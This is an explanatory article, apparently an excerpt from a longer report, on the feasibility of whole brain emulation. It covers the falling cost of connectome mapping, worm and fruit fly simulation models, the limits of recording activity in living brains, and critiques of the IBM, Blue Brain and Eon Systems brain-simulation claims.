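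In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described the mouse work as mapping a portion of the brain, and wrote that modelling all the neurons in a human brain "remains out of reach". The first complete map of a vertebrate brain will probably come from a larval zebrafish, which is small enough to map in full. They expected a fully proofread zebrafish map soon.

### What one neuron costs

The worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. The price has therefore fallen by a factor of 165 in about four decades, halving about every five years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of their survey, reports that researchers' capacity to collect brain data has grown at a similar rate across the field, increasing about fivefold per decade since the 1980s,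 or doubling about every four years.

This improvement is exponential, and few of the critics of 2011 would have been surprised by it, since Linden accepted that the tools would keep getting better. But it is much slower than Kurzweil assumed. In 2005 he claimed that brain scanning was doubling every year, which would have multiplied capacity by a thousand each decade instead of by five.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the price will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. To get there from $100 in five years, the price would have to halve every nine months. The long-run trend does not support that rate, so the projection depends on recent methods being much better than older ones.

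The work per neuron also depends on the species. Schons reports that proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, whereas a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it is much bigger and has more branches. Neurons average about 750 synapses each in the male fly and over 4,000 in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and the mouse figure excludes the synapses that many axons make outside the sample. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, ten times what the whole process costs per neuron in a small animal.

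But $1,000 may be too high for an average neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such estimates usually refer to pyramidal cells, the large neurons of the cortex, which are among the hardest to trace. Most human neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, with only a few inputs each. Nobody has proofread enough human tissue to know the average cost.

### The Wellcome estimate for a mouse

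The most detailed cost estimate for a mammalian brain map comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research foundation. According to Schons's summary, imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. The report estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and recommends mapping a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

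Proofreading 70 million neurons comes to between $100 and $300 per neuron. That is less than Schons's figure for rodents, as expected in a brain where pyramidal cells are a minority. Imaging costs only $3 or $4 per neuron, so a cheaper microscope would have made little difference to the total in 2023, and making the map affordable meant reducing the human labour of proofreading.

Software has since cut much of the proofreading work. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, proposes ways to join fragments of neurons, then scores the results on whether they have the shape of a real cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. According to Schons, it gets through about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's work, a whole mouse brain would take around 3,700 person-years, compared with Wellcome's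 estimate of 100,000. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, that would cost about $75 million.

The estimate assumes that PATHFINDER works as well across an entire brain as it did on the test images. Torn or missing sections are a major cause of tracing errors, and a larger brain gives more chances for such damage. Still, Schons, who in 2023 thought brain emulation was absurd, largely because of the Wellcome figures, changed his mind after PATHFINDER and two other advances. He now thinks mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions.

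### Swelling the tissue and labelling the cells

The other two advances are expansion microscopy and protein barcodes. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies and then add water. The gel swells evenly and stretches the tissue with it. If the tissue becomes 20 times as wide, two points 15 nanometres apart end up 300 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

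Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can show colour. Researchers can therefore attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins to identify types of synapse, which is hard to do from an electron microscope's grey images. Zanichelli and colleagues describe LICONN, a method that used a standard light microscope to trace neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as electron microscopy does. However, it took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. It recorded about 17 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second, compared with 100 to 200 million for the best electron microscopes. A faster version would have to combine the same preparation with better optics.

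Barcodes reduce the need to trace a fibre through every section. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) explains how E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags. Fluorescent stains reveal this barcode as colours. If a fibre disappears at a damaged section, the software can look for the same barcode on the other side. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 262,144 combinations. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but two cells with the same barcode cause little confusion if they are far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 tags, only about 10 million of a human brain's neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

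Payne wrote that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost of a mouse map, which is true at the top of Wellcome's range. He predicted that barcodes and expansion together would cut the total cost at least a hundredfold and make a whole mouse map possible by the end of 2029. Payne is a developer of the method, and his forecast requires E11 Bio to increase both the volume it images and the variety of its barcodes about tenfold every year.

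Getting the barcodes into the cells is also difficult. Researchers usually deliver the genes with viruses, and one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. Living cells have to make the barcodes, so a human donor would need the gene treatment before death, and brains already in storage can't be barcoded.

### The arithmetic for a human brain

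At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, a map of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1 per neuron, it would cost $86 billion. For the map to cost about $1 billion, the price would have to fall to roughly one cent per neuron.

Imaging time depends more on a brain's volume than on its number of neurons. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts a mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain at about 1.2 million, which is 2,400 times as large. Imaging a mouse brain would take 100 microscope-years by Wellcome's figures (20 microscopes for five years) and 80 by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate (20 microscopes for four years). In the human column below, imaging time and cost are the mouse figures multiplied by 2,400, and the proofreading figure is based on PATHFINDER's speed.

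| | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Electron microscope time | 80–100 microscope-years | 190,000–240,000 microscope-years |
| Imaging cost | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | 3,700 person-years | 9 million person-years |

Twenty microscopes would need around 10,000 years to image a human brain. Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 to 24,000 microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 30,000. They compare the necessary facilities to modern semiconductor plants.

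The calculation also shows that mapping human neurons cannot cost as little as $1 each with today's electron microscopes, even if proofreading becomes free, because imaging alone would cost between $5.60 and $8.40 per neuron. Expansion microscopy might solve this. Payne expects it to match electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, which would bring imaging to between 56 and 84 cents per neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that an optimised version would need 16,000 microscope-years to image a human brain, or 1,600 microscopes running for a decade. The estimate assumes that engineers can combine LICONN's resolution with a microscope that is 56 times as fast, which nobody has yet done.

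Proofreading a human map at PATHFINDER's speed would cost about $180 billion at $10 an hour, or $2 per neuron. The work would take 900,000 people ten years, and recruiting them would be harder than finding the money, so in practice a human map has to wait until software can do nearly all the correction. Schons reports that many experts believe such software is close, and extrapolates that the first human map would then cost about $100 billion. The imaging costs in the table are several times higher, partly because Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, while the table uses 2,400, the ratio of the two brains' volumes.

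### Storing the images

A raw scan of a mouse brain takes up between half an exabyte and one exabyte (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Payne notes that keeping it in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, several times what Wellcome expected the imaging to cost. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). They put the world's total digital storage at around 16 zettabytes in 2025, so one brain would fill at least an eighth of it. Scaling up from the existing human sample gives a similar total, since 1.2 million samples of 1,400 terabytes each would take up 1.7 zettabytes.

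The best compression methods shrink the images by a factor of 128 without harming the tracing, which would reduce a human scan to about 20 exabytes. A scan lasting one year would produce about 600 terabits of raw data per second. The particle detectors at CERN already produce data at more than ten times that rate, although they discard most of it immediately.

Brain mappers can't discard data so freely. The bare wiring list, at about 460 trillion bytes, would be millions of times smaller than the raw images. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough image data to show structures inside the cells, because nobody yet knows which details affect how a brain behaves. Researchers cannot rescan the same brain to recover data they deleted.

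### What a 2045 date requires

The largest finished map, of a male fly, has 166,691 neurons. Maps would have to double in size about 19 times to cover a human brain. Reaching that size by 2045 would take one doubling a year from 2026, which is Kurzweil's rate for brain scanning. The record has doubled about nine times in the 40 years since the worm map. Progress has been faster since 2020, when the largest proofread map covered half a fly brain and had 25,000 neurons. The record has since doubled about every two years, and at that pace researchers would reach the human brain in the 2060s.

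These doublings are a crude guide because maps grow in jumps, from one animal to the next. The next large jump is to the mouse, which would come around 2035 with yearly doubling. That is within the period Wellcome recommended, but later than Payne and Schons expect. A complete, proofread map of a mouse brain by the mid-2030s would be good evidence that a human map by 2045 is possible. If that map is still unfinished in 2040, the 2045 date will be very hard to defend.

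The price would also have to fall faster than it has. If mapping a mammalian neuron costs $1,000 now and the human project has to begin by 2040 to finish on time, the price must halve every 17 months to reach $1, or every 10 months to reach one cent. Over the past four decades, it has halved about every five years. A government willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars could start at a higher price, but it would still have to build the microscopes and prepare the tissue.

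Even a finished map would be of a dead brain, and would leave open how the cells behave. X-ray microscopes can leave a sample in one piece, but they too need removed and prepared tissue. The methods that work on living brains are far too coarse or too shallow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the resolution of functional MRI at about 100 microns, thousands of times the width of the gap at a synapse. Two-photon microscopes can resolve details of about one micron, but only to a depth of about a millimetre.

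The falling cost of connectomes does not bring Kurzweil's gradual form of uploading any closer. That form has to happen in a living person, and every connectome so far has been made from a dead animal or a piece of tissue removed from a body.

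## Is a wiring diagram enough to reproduce a brain?

Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, although it ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. It has 302 neurons, biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a model of its whole nervous system. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons reports a common objection to his own field, that people who cannot build a convincing digital worm have little hope of building anything larger.

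### Digital worms

Researchers have been trying to simulate the nematode since 1991, when two of them modelled how the worm crawls. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, two teams published more ambitious plans in the late 1990s, but neither project got underway. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a model that responded to virtual pokes on its head and did little else.

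OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, tried to model the worm at every level, from ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, to the movement of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that biologists had measured only a small subset of the worm's channels, so the modellers filled the gaps with values from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot sense anything because signals pass only from its neurons to its body. It also does not yet learn or find food by smell, both of which real worms do.

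BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, sends signals both ways between brain and body. Its virtual worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it using 96 muscles. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each in fine detail. Its builders checked five of them against electrical recordings from real neurons and estimated the properties of the others from their roles. They did not know how strong the synapses were, so they used software to search for strengths that reproduced the patterns in recorded worm activity.

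Brunton and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that lifelike movement proves little about the brain model that produces it. They connected the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body, randomly assigning signals from the fly's legs to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The hybrid walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. Only the added network learned, and a randomly wired "brain" would have worked just as well. A better test of an emulation is to silence the same neuron in the model and in the animal, then compare their behavior.

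### What the map leaves out

To simulate a brain from its connectome, a modeller needs to know each synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next cell) and strength. Software can often tell from a microscope image which chemical a synapse releases, and the chemical usually indicates the sign. Strength is harder to infer. Schons cites a 2021 study of mouse cortex in which larger synapses were stronger, but *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar-looking synapses can behave differently. Some synapses in mice appear to send no signal.

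A circuit of two neurons, A and B, that connect to each other shows why the strength of synapses matters. A at first fires 10 spikes per second above its resting rate, and each synapse passes on the extra activity multiplied by its strength. At a strength of 0.9, the extra activity falls to 3.5 after ten passes and soon dies away. At exactly 1 it stays at 10, so the pair can store a memory that something happened. At 1.1 it reaches 26 after ten passes and keeps growing, as in a seizure. If B inhibits A with a strength of −1, A's activity swings above and below its resting rate, which produces a rhythm. All four circuits have the same wiring diagram, and a 10 percent error in the strengths is enough to make stable activity grow out of control.

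Real brains have ways to keep activity within bounds, so they may be less sensitive than this. Artificial neural networks also tolerate a lot of rounding in their connection strengths. But Kording and colleagues say nobody knows how such errors would build up in a model of a brain.

Most connectomes also leave out the ion channels. Two neurons with the same shape and connections can respond differently to the same input if their channels differ in type or location. Gap junctions, which let current flow directly from one cell into another, are so small that researchers often miss some of them.

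Neuromodulators are even harder to add to a map because they can drift past many cells and change how all of them respond. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that often act this way. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that worm neurons have, on average, more connections through neuropeptides than through synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides. Modellers also leave out hormones and glia, the brain cells that support neurons and can influence their synapses.

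Finally, a map shows a brain at one moment. To learn, a model also needs the rules for how synapses strengthen and weaken in response to spike timing, neuromodulators and each synapse's recent history. An upload with accurate synapses but without those rules might keep a person's old memories but could not form new ones.

### Signals in living worms

Biologists can now check how well the worm's wiring predicts its activity. Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton used light to stimulate the neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording from the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but a model the group built from the wiring did not reproduce the flow of signals they had measured. Neurons often responded to cells they had no synapses with. In pairs that seemed likely to communicate outside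 synapses, the responses were weaker in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides.

Matthew Creamer, a researcher in the same group, then trained a model on some of the recordings, limiting it to the worm's real connections. The model predicted the remaining recordings, including responses between neurons with no direct connection. It did poorly when the wiring was scrambled or the limit was removed. The wiring therefore carries a lot of information about activity, but researchers needed recordings from living worms to make use of it. For most of the years since 1986 they had no way to make such recordings, so the lack of a digital worm is weaker evidence against emulation than the objection suggests.

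Individual differences make the problem worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity therefore mixes two nervous systems, and most of the existing data would have to be combined this way.

### How complicated is one neuron?

Most models of large brains treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London examined how much this leaves out. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model well.

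Most of this complexity came from the NMDA receptor, which responds more strongly when the surrounding membrane is already active. This lets a single branch of the neuron amplify inputs that arrive together. When the researchers removed these receptors from the detailed model, an artificial network with only one hidden layer could match it. An ordinary connectome shows the synapses but not how many of these receptors each synapse has.

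The result raises estimates of the computing power an emulation needs. Schons estimates that a digital neuron needs 1 million to 10 million operations per second. A brain of 86 billion neurons would then need between 9 × 10^16 and 9 × 10^17, or 9 to 86 times Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16. One of the successful networks in the 2021 study had seven layers of 128 units. Linking each layer to the next takes 128 × 128 connections, or about 98,000 across all seven layers, and the network must recalculate them every millisecond. One neuron therefore requires roughly 100 million multiplications per second, excluding the network's inputs and its record of earlier activity. A brain built this way would need at least 8 × 10^18 operations per second.

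This figure is probably too high for most of the brain, since the cerebellum's numerous granule cells are much simpler. The study also matched a computer model of a neuron rather than a living one, and it did not show that the brain depends on every detail of the cell's response. Even if the figure is right, it would delay Kurzweil's timetable by only about 13 years. It is about 860 times his estimate, or ten doublings, and he now says that computing doubles every sixteen months.

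Moving data between processors is a more immediate problem than arithmetic. Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University ran a model of 86 billion simple point neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, using a scan of Feng's brain to guide how densely the regions connect. The model took ten hours to simulate five minutes because the processors spent so long exchanging data.

Finding the right values to compute with may be even harder. Schons says that a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers, which would mean about 4 × 10^15 for a human brain. Researchers usually have too few measurements to determine these numbers, and many combinations may fit the same recordings.

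### What wiring can predict in a fly

Two models of the fruit fly suggest that some of this detail may be unnecessary. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole central brain, as simple points. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold before leaking away. The team took the wiring from a connectome and used software that identifies each neuron's neurotransmitter to determine whether its connections excite or inhibit. They took the other values from earlier studies and adjusted only one themselves, the amount by which each synapse changes the voltage.

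When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the team shuffled them. The team then used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. Eleven types picked at random would have included only one or two of the 14 that caused extension.

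The model was usually right when it predicted an effect, but it missed 4 of the 14 types that had one. Two errors from a separate comparison with earlier feeding experiments help to explain such misses. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. The model therefore failed with the cell type Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by quieting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed with the cell type Usnea. Blocking a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides made the flies behave as if the cell had been silenced, which suggests that it communicates through chemicals the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues also did not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

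Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled in the missing values in another way. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types from the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike, which cut the number of unknown values from more than a million to 734. They then trained the model on video clips until it could detect the direction of motion, without using any recordings of neural activity.

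The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker, and together the models got all 32 right. They also identified the two families of neurons known to detect the direction of movement. With the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted responses to brightness well but did poorly on direction. The wiring was therefore enough to predict responses to brightness, but to predict responses to direction, the researchers also had to know what the circuit is for.

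Kording and colleagues object that values found in this way may be right only for the task used in training. Extending the method to a whole brain would be difficult partly because nobody knows exactly what most of the brain's circuits do, a point the neuroscientist Ila Fiete made in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* The fly's visual system is also unusually regular, with nearly the same small circuit repeated hundreds of times. Like Shiu's team, Lappalainen and colleagues left out gap junctions, neuromodulators and glia, so both models show that these details can be ignored for some purposes. But neither model learns, and neither shows that the same details can be ignored when copying a memory.

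### Recording from a living brain

Modellers could settle many of the unknown values and check the result if they could record every neuron in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has done this in any animal. Their standard is recording over 90 percent of the neurons at once, in enough detail to distinguish individual cells and spikes.

| Animal | Largest share of neurons recorded together | Images per second |
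|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 50% | Mostly 10 or fewer |
| Larval zebrafish | 70–80% | About 1 |
| Fruit fly | About 1% | 8–12 |
| Mouse | 1–2% | 6–10 |

These figures from Schons are for calcium imaging. Researchers give the animal's neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, then film the brain through a microscope. If they take one image per second, a neuron can fire many times between images. Newer proteins respond directly to voltage and allow up to 200 images per second, but so far only in smaller volumes and for short periods. Electrodes can record the timing of every spike, but only in hundreds or thousands of cells.

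People cannot ethically receive the genes just for an experiment, so human recordings depend on implanted electrodes, which might pick up about 1,000 neurons. Reaching all 86 billion would take 26 doublings. Kording and colleagues report that the scale of electrical recording doubles about every seven years, and at that rate it would reach the whole brain in about 2200. The trend may not last that long, because tissue scatters light and heats up under it, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain might not be possible until late this century, and recording a whole human brain may never be possible.

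By contrast, mapmakers can cut up a preserved brain and image the pieces in parallel for as long as they like. Researchers will therefore probably have complete maps of large brains long before they have complete recordings of brain activity, and will have to infer much of that activity from structure.

### Boyden's proposal

Ed Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist who helped invent expansion microscopy, thinks a brain can be reproduced from a map only if the map shows molecules as well as wiring. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in his lab, told the McGovern Institute that the worm proves a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failure to build a digital worm is weak evidence for this, since its modellers lacked much else, but Leifer's recordings also support it.

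In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Kording (2025) proposed collecting all the necessary data from the same worms. Researchers would first stimulate each neuron with light and record how the others respond. They would then preserve the worm, expand its tissue, and map its wiring and the molecules at its synapses and in its membranes. Earlier researchers had gathered most of these kinds of data, but from different worms, so nobody could match a neuron's molecules to its behaviour.

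Boyden also co-wrote the Kording paper, which has 25 authors and extends the plan to larger brains. It proposes training a machine-learning system to estimate the electrical properties of a synapse or a piece of a neuron from an image in which its molecules are labelled. The system would give a range for each estimate to show how uncertain it is. To train the system, researchers would measure living tissue while applying drugs or light, then preserve and image the same tissue. They would need recordings of enough examples of each kind of part, but not of whole brains. Once trained, the system could be applied to any brain mapped in the same way.

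The training data do not exist yet. Kording and colleagues estimate that the data would have to cover hundreds of classes of synapse, each under several conditions, and they list many ways the plan could fail. A synapse's strength depends on the location and chemical state of its receptors as well as their number, and some of that chemical state may disappear at death or during preservation. A system trained on mice might not work on people. The researchers suggest starting with the retina, because biologists know its cell types well and can control exactly what light it receives. They accept that if the method fails there, the whole programme fails.

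Boyden's lab develops the microscopy that would supply the labels, so he has a professional interest in them being important. But researchers can test the proposal independently by comparing predictions based on wiring and molecules with predictions based on wiring alone.

### Which details matter?

Researchers disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Some think recordings of activity will be enough, while others want models of the cell's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call it a strictly empirical question, and small animals offer a way to answer it. A team would collect as much data as it could on the wiring, molecules, activity and behaviour of the same animals, build the fullest model possible, and then remove one kind of information at a time. If the model predicts just as well without the gap junctions, for example, people working on larger brains can leave them out.

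Schons estimates that a project of this kind on an insect would cost about $100 million and produce a well-validated emulation in three to eight years. The Allen Institute gave the same range in 2026 for the fruit fly and larval zebrafish. Schons's budget leaves out additional experiments on the growth and pruning of connections and on the interaction of neuromodulators. He writes that these experiments are probably necessary but declines to guess what they would cost.

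The worm would need less equipment but still a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial networks, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. The rate at which errors shrank as the training data grew suggests that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, describes a plan to automate the work and record tens of thousands of worms while stimulating their neurons in many combinations.

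Findings from the worm may not apply to people, because many of its neurons produce no spikes and it relies heavily on neuropeptides. Flies and fish are better guides, since their neurons mostly signal with spikes. They also learn, which would allow an experiment closer to uploading. Researchers could train some flies to avoid a smell and others to approach it, map their brains, and test whether an emulation built from each map reacts to the smell as that fly did.

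## What happened when projects announced a simulated or uploaded brain?

Nobody has yet run that experiment on trained flies, but several groups have announced a simulated or uploaded brain. Much of the sharpest criticism of these announcements has come from people who want brain emulation to succeed.

### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM announced a simulation of a cortex on the scale of a cat's, with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but hundreds of times slower than a living brain. The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

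"Cat-scale" referred only to the number of parts. Each simulated neuron was a single point with no branches. The wiring was based on published statistics about how the layers of the cortex connect, not on the brain of an actual cat. The model had no body, and IBM did not report that it could do anything a cat does.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, had been building his own brain simulation on IBM computers since 2005. Days after the announcement, he sent an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the claim a hoax and a publicity stunt. He wrote that the points IBM used to represent neurons left out almost everything in a real neuron, including its branches and ion channels, and that the simulation was nowhere near as complex as an ant's brain. He also said its size was unremarkable because the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had run a model with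 100 billion similar points in 2005. IBM replied that it stood by the science.

Markram was a competitor, but he was right that the number of simulated neurons meant little. By that measure, computers would have overtaken the human brain in 2005. Modha's group made a similar point in 2012, when it simulated 530 billion neurons and said that this was not a realistic simulation of a human brain. The group mainly wanted to design computers that use very little power, so it hardly mattered whether the simulation resembled a cat's brain. In 2014 it produced TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that ran on less than a tenth of a watt.

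### Markram's ten-year promise

Markram himself had made a bolder claim a few months earlier. As Mineault recalls, he told a TED audience in 2009 that if his Blue Brain project succeeded, he would send them a hologram of an emulated brain in ten years.

Blue Brain began with the details that IBM left out. In a first-person account published by Weizmann USA, its builders describe recording a cell's electrical properties by pressing the tip of a glass pipette against its membrane, and reconstructing hundreds of neurons in three dimensions. In 2005, modelling one neuron took a three-year doctoral project, but they expected to move quickly to larger circuits. They planned to fill the gaps in their data with general rules about how the brain is organised, and said they had already found some.

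In 2015 the team published a model of just under a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Software packed reconstructed neurons into a block, placed synapses where the neurons' branches came close together, and then removed some to match measurements from real tissue. The model therefore represented typical rat cortex, not the traced wiring of any one rat. It reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in slices of cortex and in living animals.

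By then Markram was also leading the Human Brain Project, a much larger effort that the European Commission had chosen in 2013 for about €1 billion of funding over ten years. Its most prominent goal was to build large simulations of rodent and human brains. More than 100 institutions took part. In 2014 the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from its core programme. That July, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more added their names. They called the project's approach too narrow and its management poor, asked for an independent review, and threatened a boycott. Markram and his colleagues replied that neuroscience already produced an enormous amount of data and that the project existed to bring it together.

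A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. Mineault writes that Markram lost the leadership in 2015 and that the project turned partly towards building shared computing tools for neuroscience. Gary Marcus, an editor of the 2014 essay collection that Mineault reviewed, and Christof Koch, then at the Allen Institute, had predicted in the book's afterword that the simulations would face a backlash, but not until the 2020s. Mineault blames the unwieldy consortium and Markram's promises, but most of all the decision to concentrate on computation. The simulations needed measurements from inside cells, but the project never planned to make them, and in many cases the necessary tools didn't exist.

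The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, new kinds of brain-inspired computer, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software. One of its groups built simplified models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures start, and began testing them in a clinical trial. The hologram that Markram had promised for 2019 never appeared.

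Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. Its largest circuit, a later model of the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch, had 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. In an assessment that Mineault quotes, reviewers for the journal eLife called the results solid but said that a much smaller portion of the model would likely have produced them. Markram, whose group built the model, had made a stronger version of this complaint against IBM, which he accused of chasing size for its own sake.

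### Eon's fruit fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandy arena, stops to clean its antennae, finds slices of banana and eats. Beside it, dots light up in the shape of a fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that a complete emulation was producing several behaviours for the first time. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), by the company's chief executive, went further and called the fly "a real uploaded animal".

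The brain was mostly the Shiu model of simple point neurons, and Philip Shiu was part of the Eon team. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team connected it to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The two exchange signals in a loop with four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
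2. The brain model calculates how that activity spreads through the wiring.
3. Software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk faster" or "turn left".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

In a real fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry commands to the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn them into coordinated leg movements. Eon's model had no nerve cord. The team instead used controllers, which are programs that researchers had already trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

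| Behaviour | Signal from the brain model | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A descending neuron sets the forward speed | An existing controller moves the six legs |
| Turning | Two types of descending neuron set the direction | The walking controller carries out the turn |
| Grooming | Descending neurons linked to the antennae start it | A controller moves the forelegs |
| Feeding | A motor neuron for the proboscis starts it | The virtual body carries it out |
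| Escape | Neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons | Not yet built |

Eon Systems compares these signals to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which reveal a lot about where the car will go without a simulation of its engine. The comparison is reasonable, but the brain model did not have to compute the movements of walking. Some of the press missed this. Barrientos, in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, reported that the fly walked and groomed without AI training. A second model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, calculated the activity of the fly's visual neurons, but Eon called that activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

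### The case against calling it an upload

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation and hopes uploading will one day work, called the video misleading. He said hundreds of fly researchers were making good progress towards eventually understanding how the fly's circuits produce intelligent behaviour. He considered the connectome a milestone on the way to that goal.

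The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, another supporter of brain preservation, argued that Eon's video would have looked much the same if a short script had replaced the connectome. The script would make the fly groom when it sensed dust, feed when it sensed sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The connectome might be producing realistic activity inside the model, but a viewer could not tell from the video.

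Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already balance and step hides mistakes in the brain model, because it will turn even a badly timed signal into a plausible step. The arena may have hidden more mistakes. If the fly meets dust, then a smell, then food, there may be only one sensible response at each moment, so the brain model would never have to choose.

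Eon had already conceded many of the facts behind these objections. Andregg said in his announcement that the fly could not form long-term memories, and that the team could not trace the motor neurons into the body because nobody had scanned the original fly's body. The technical post adds that the model lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and that the team set some of the links between neurons and movements by hand. It says the results do not prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does. But the post appeared after the claim had reached millions of people. The experts The Verge interviewed found it more cautious than the announcement, but still not cautious enough.

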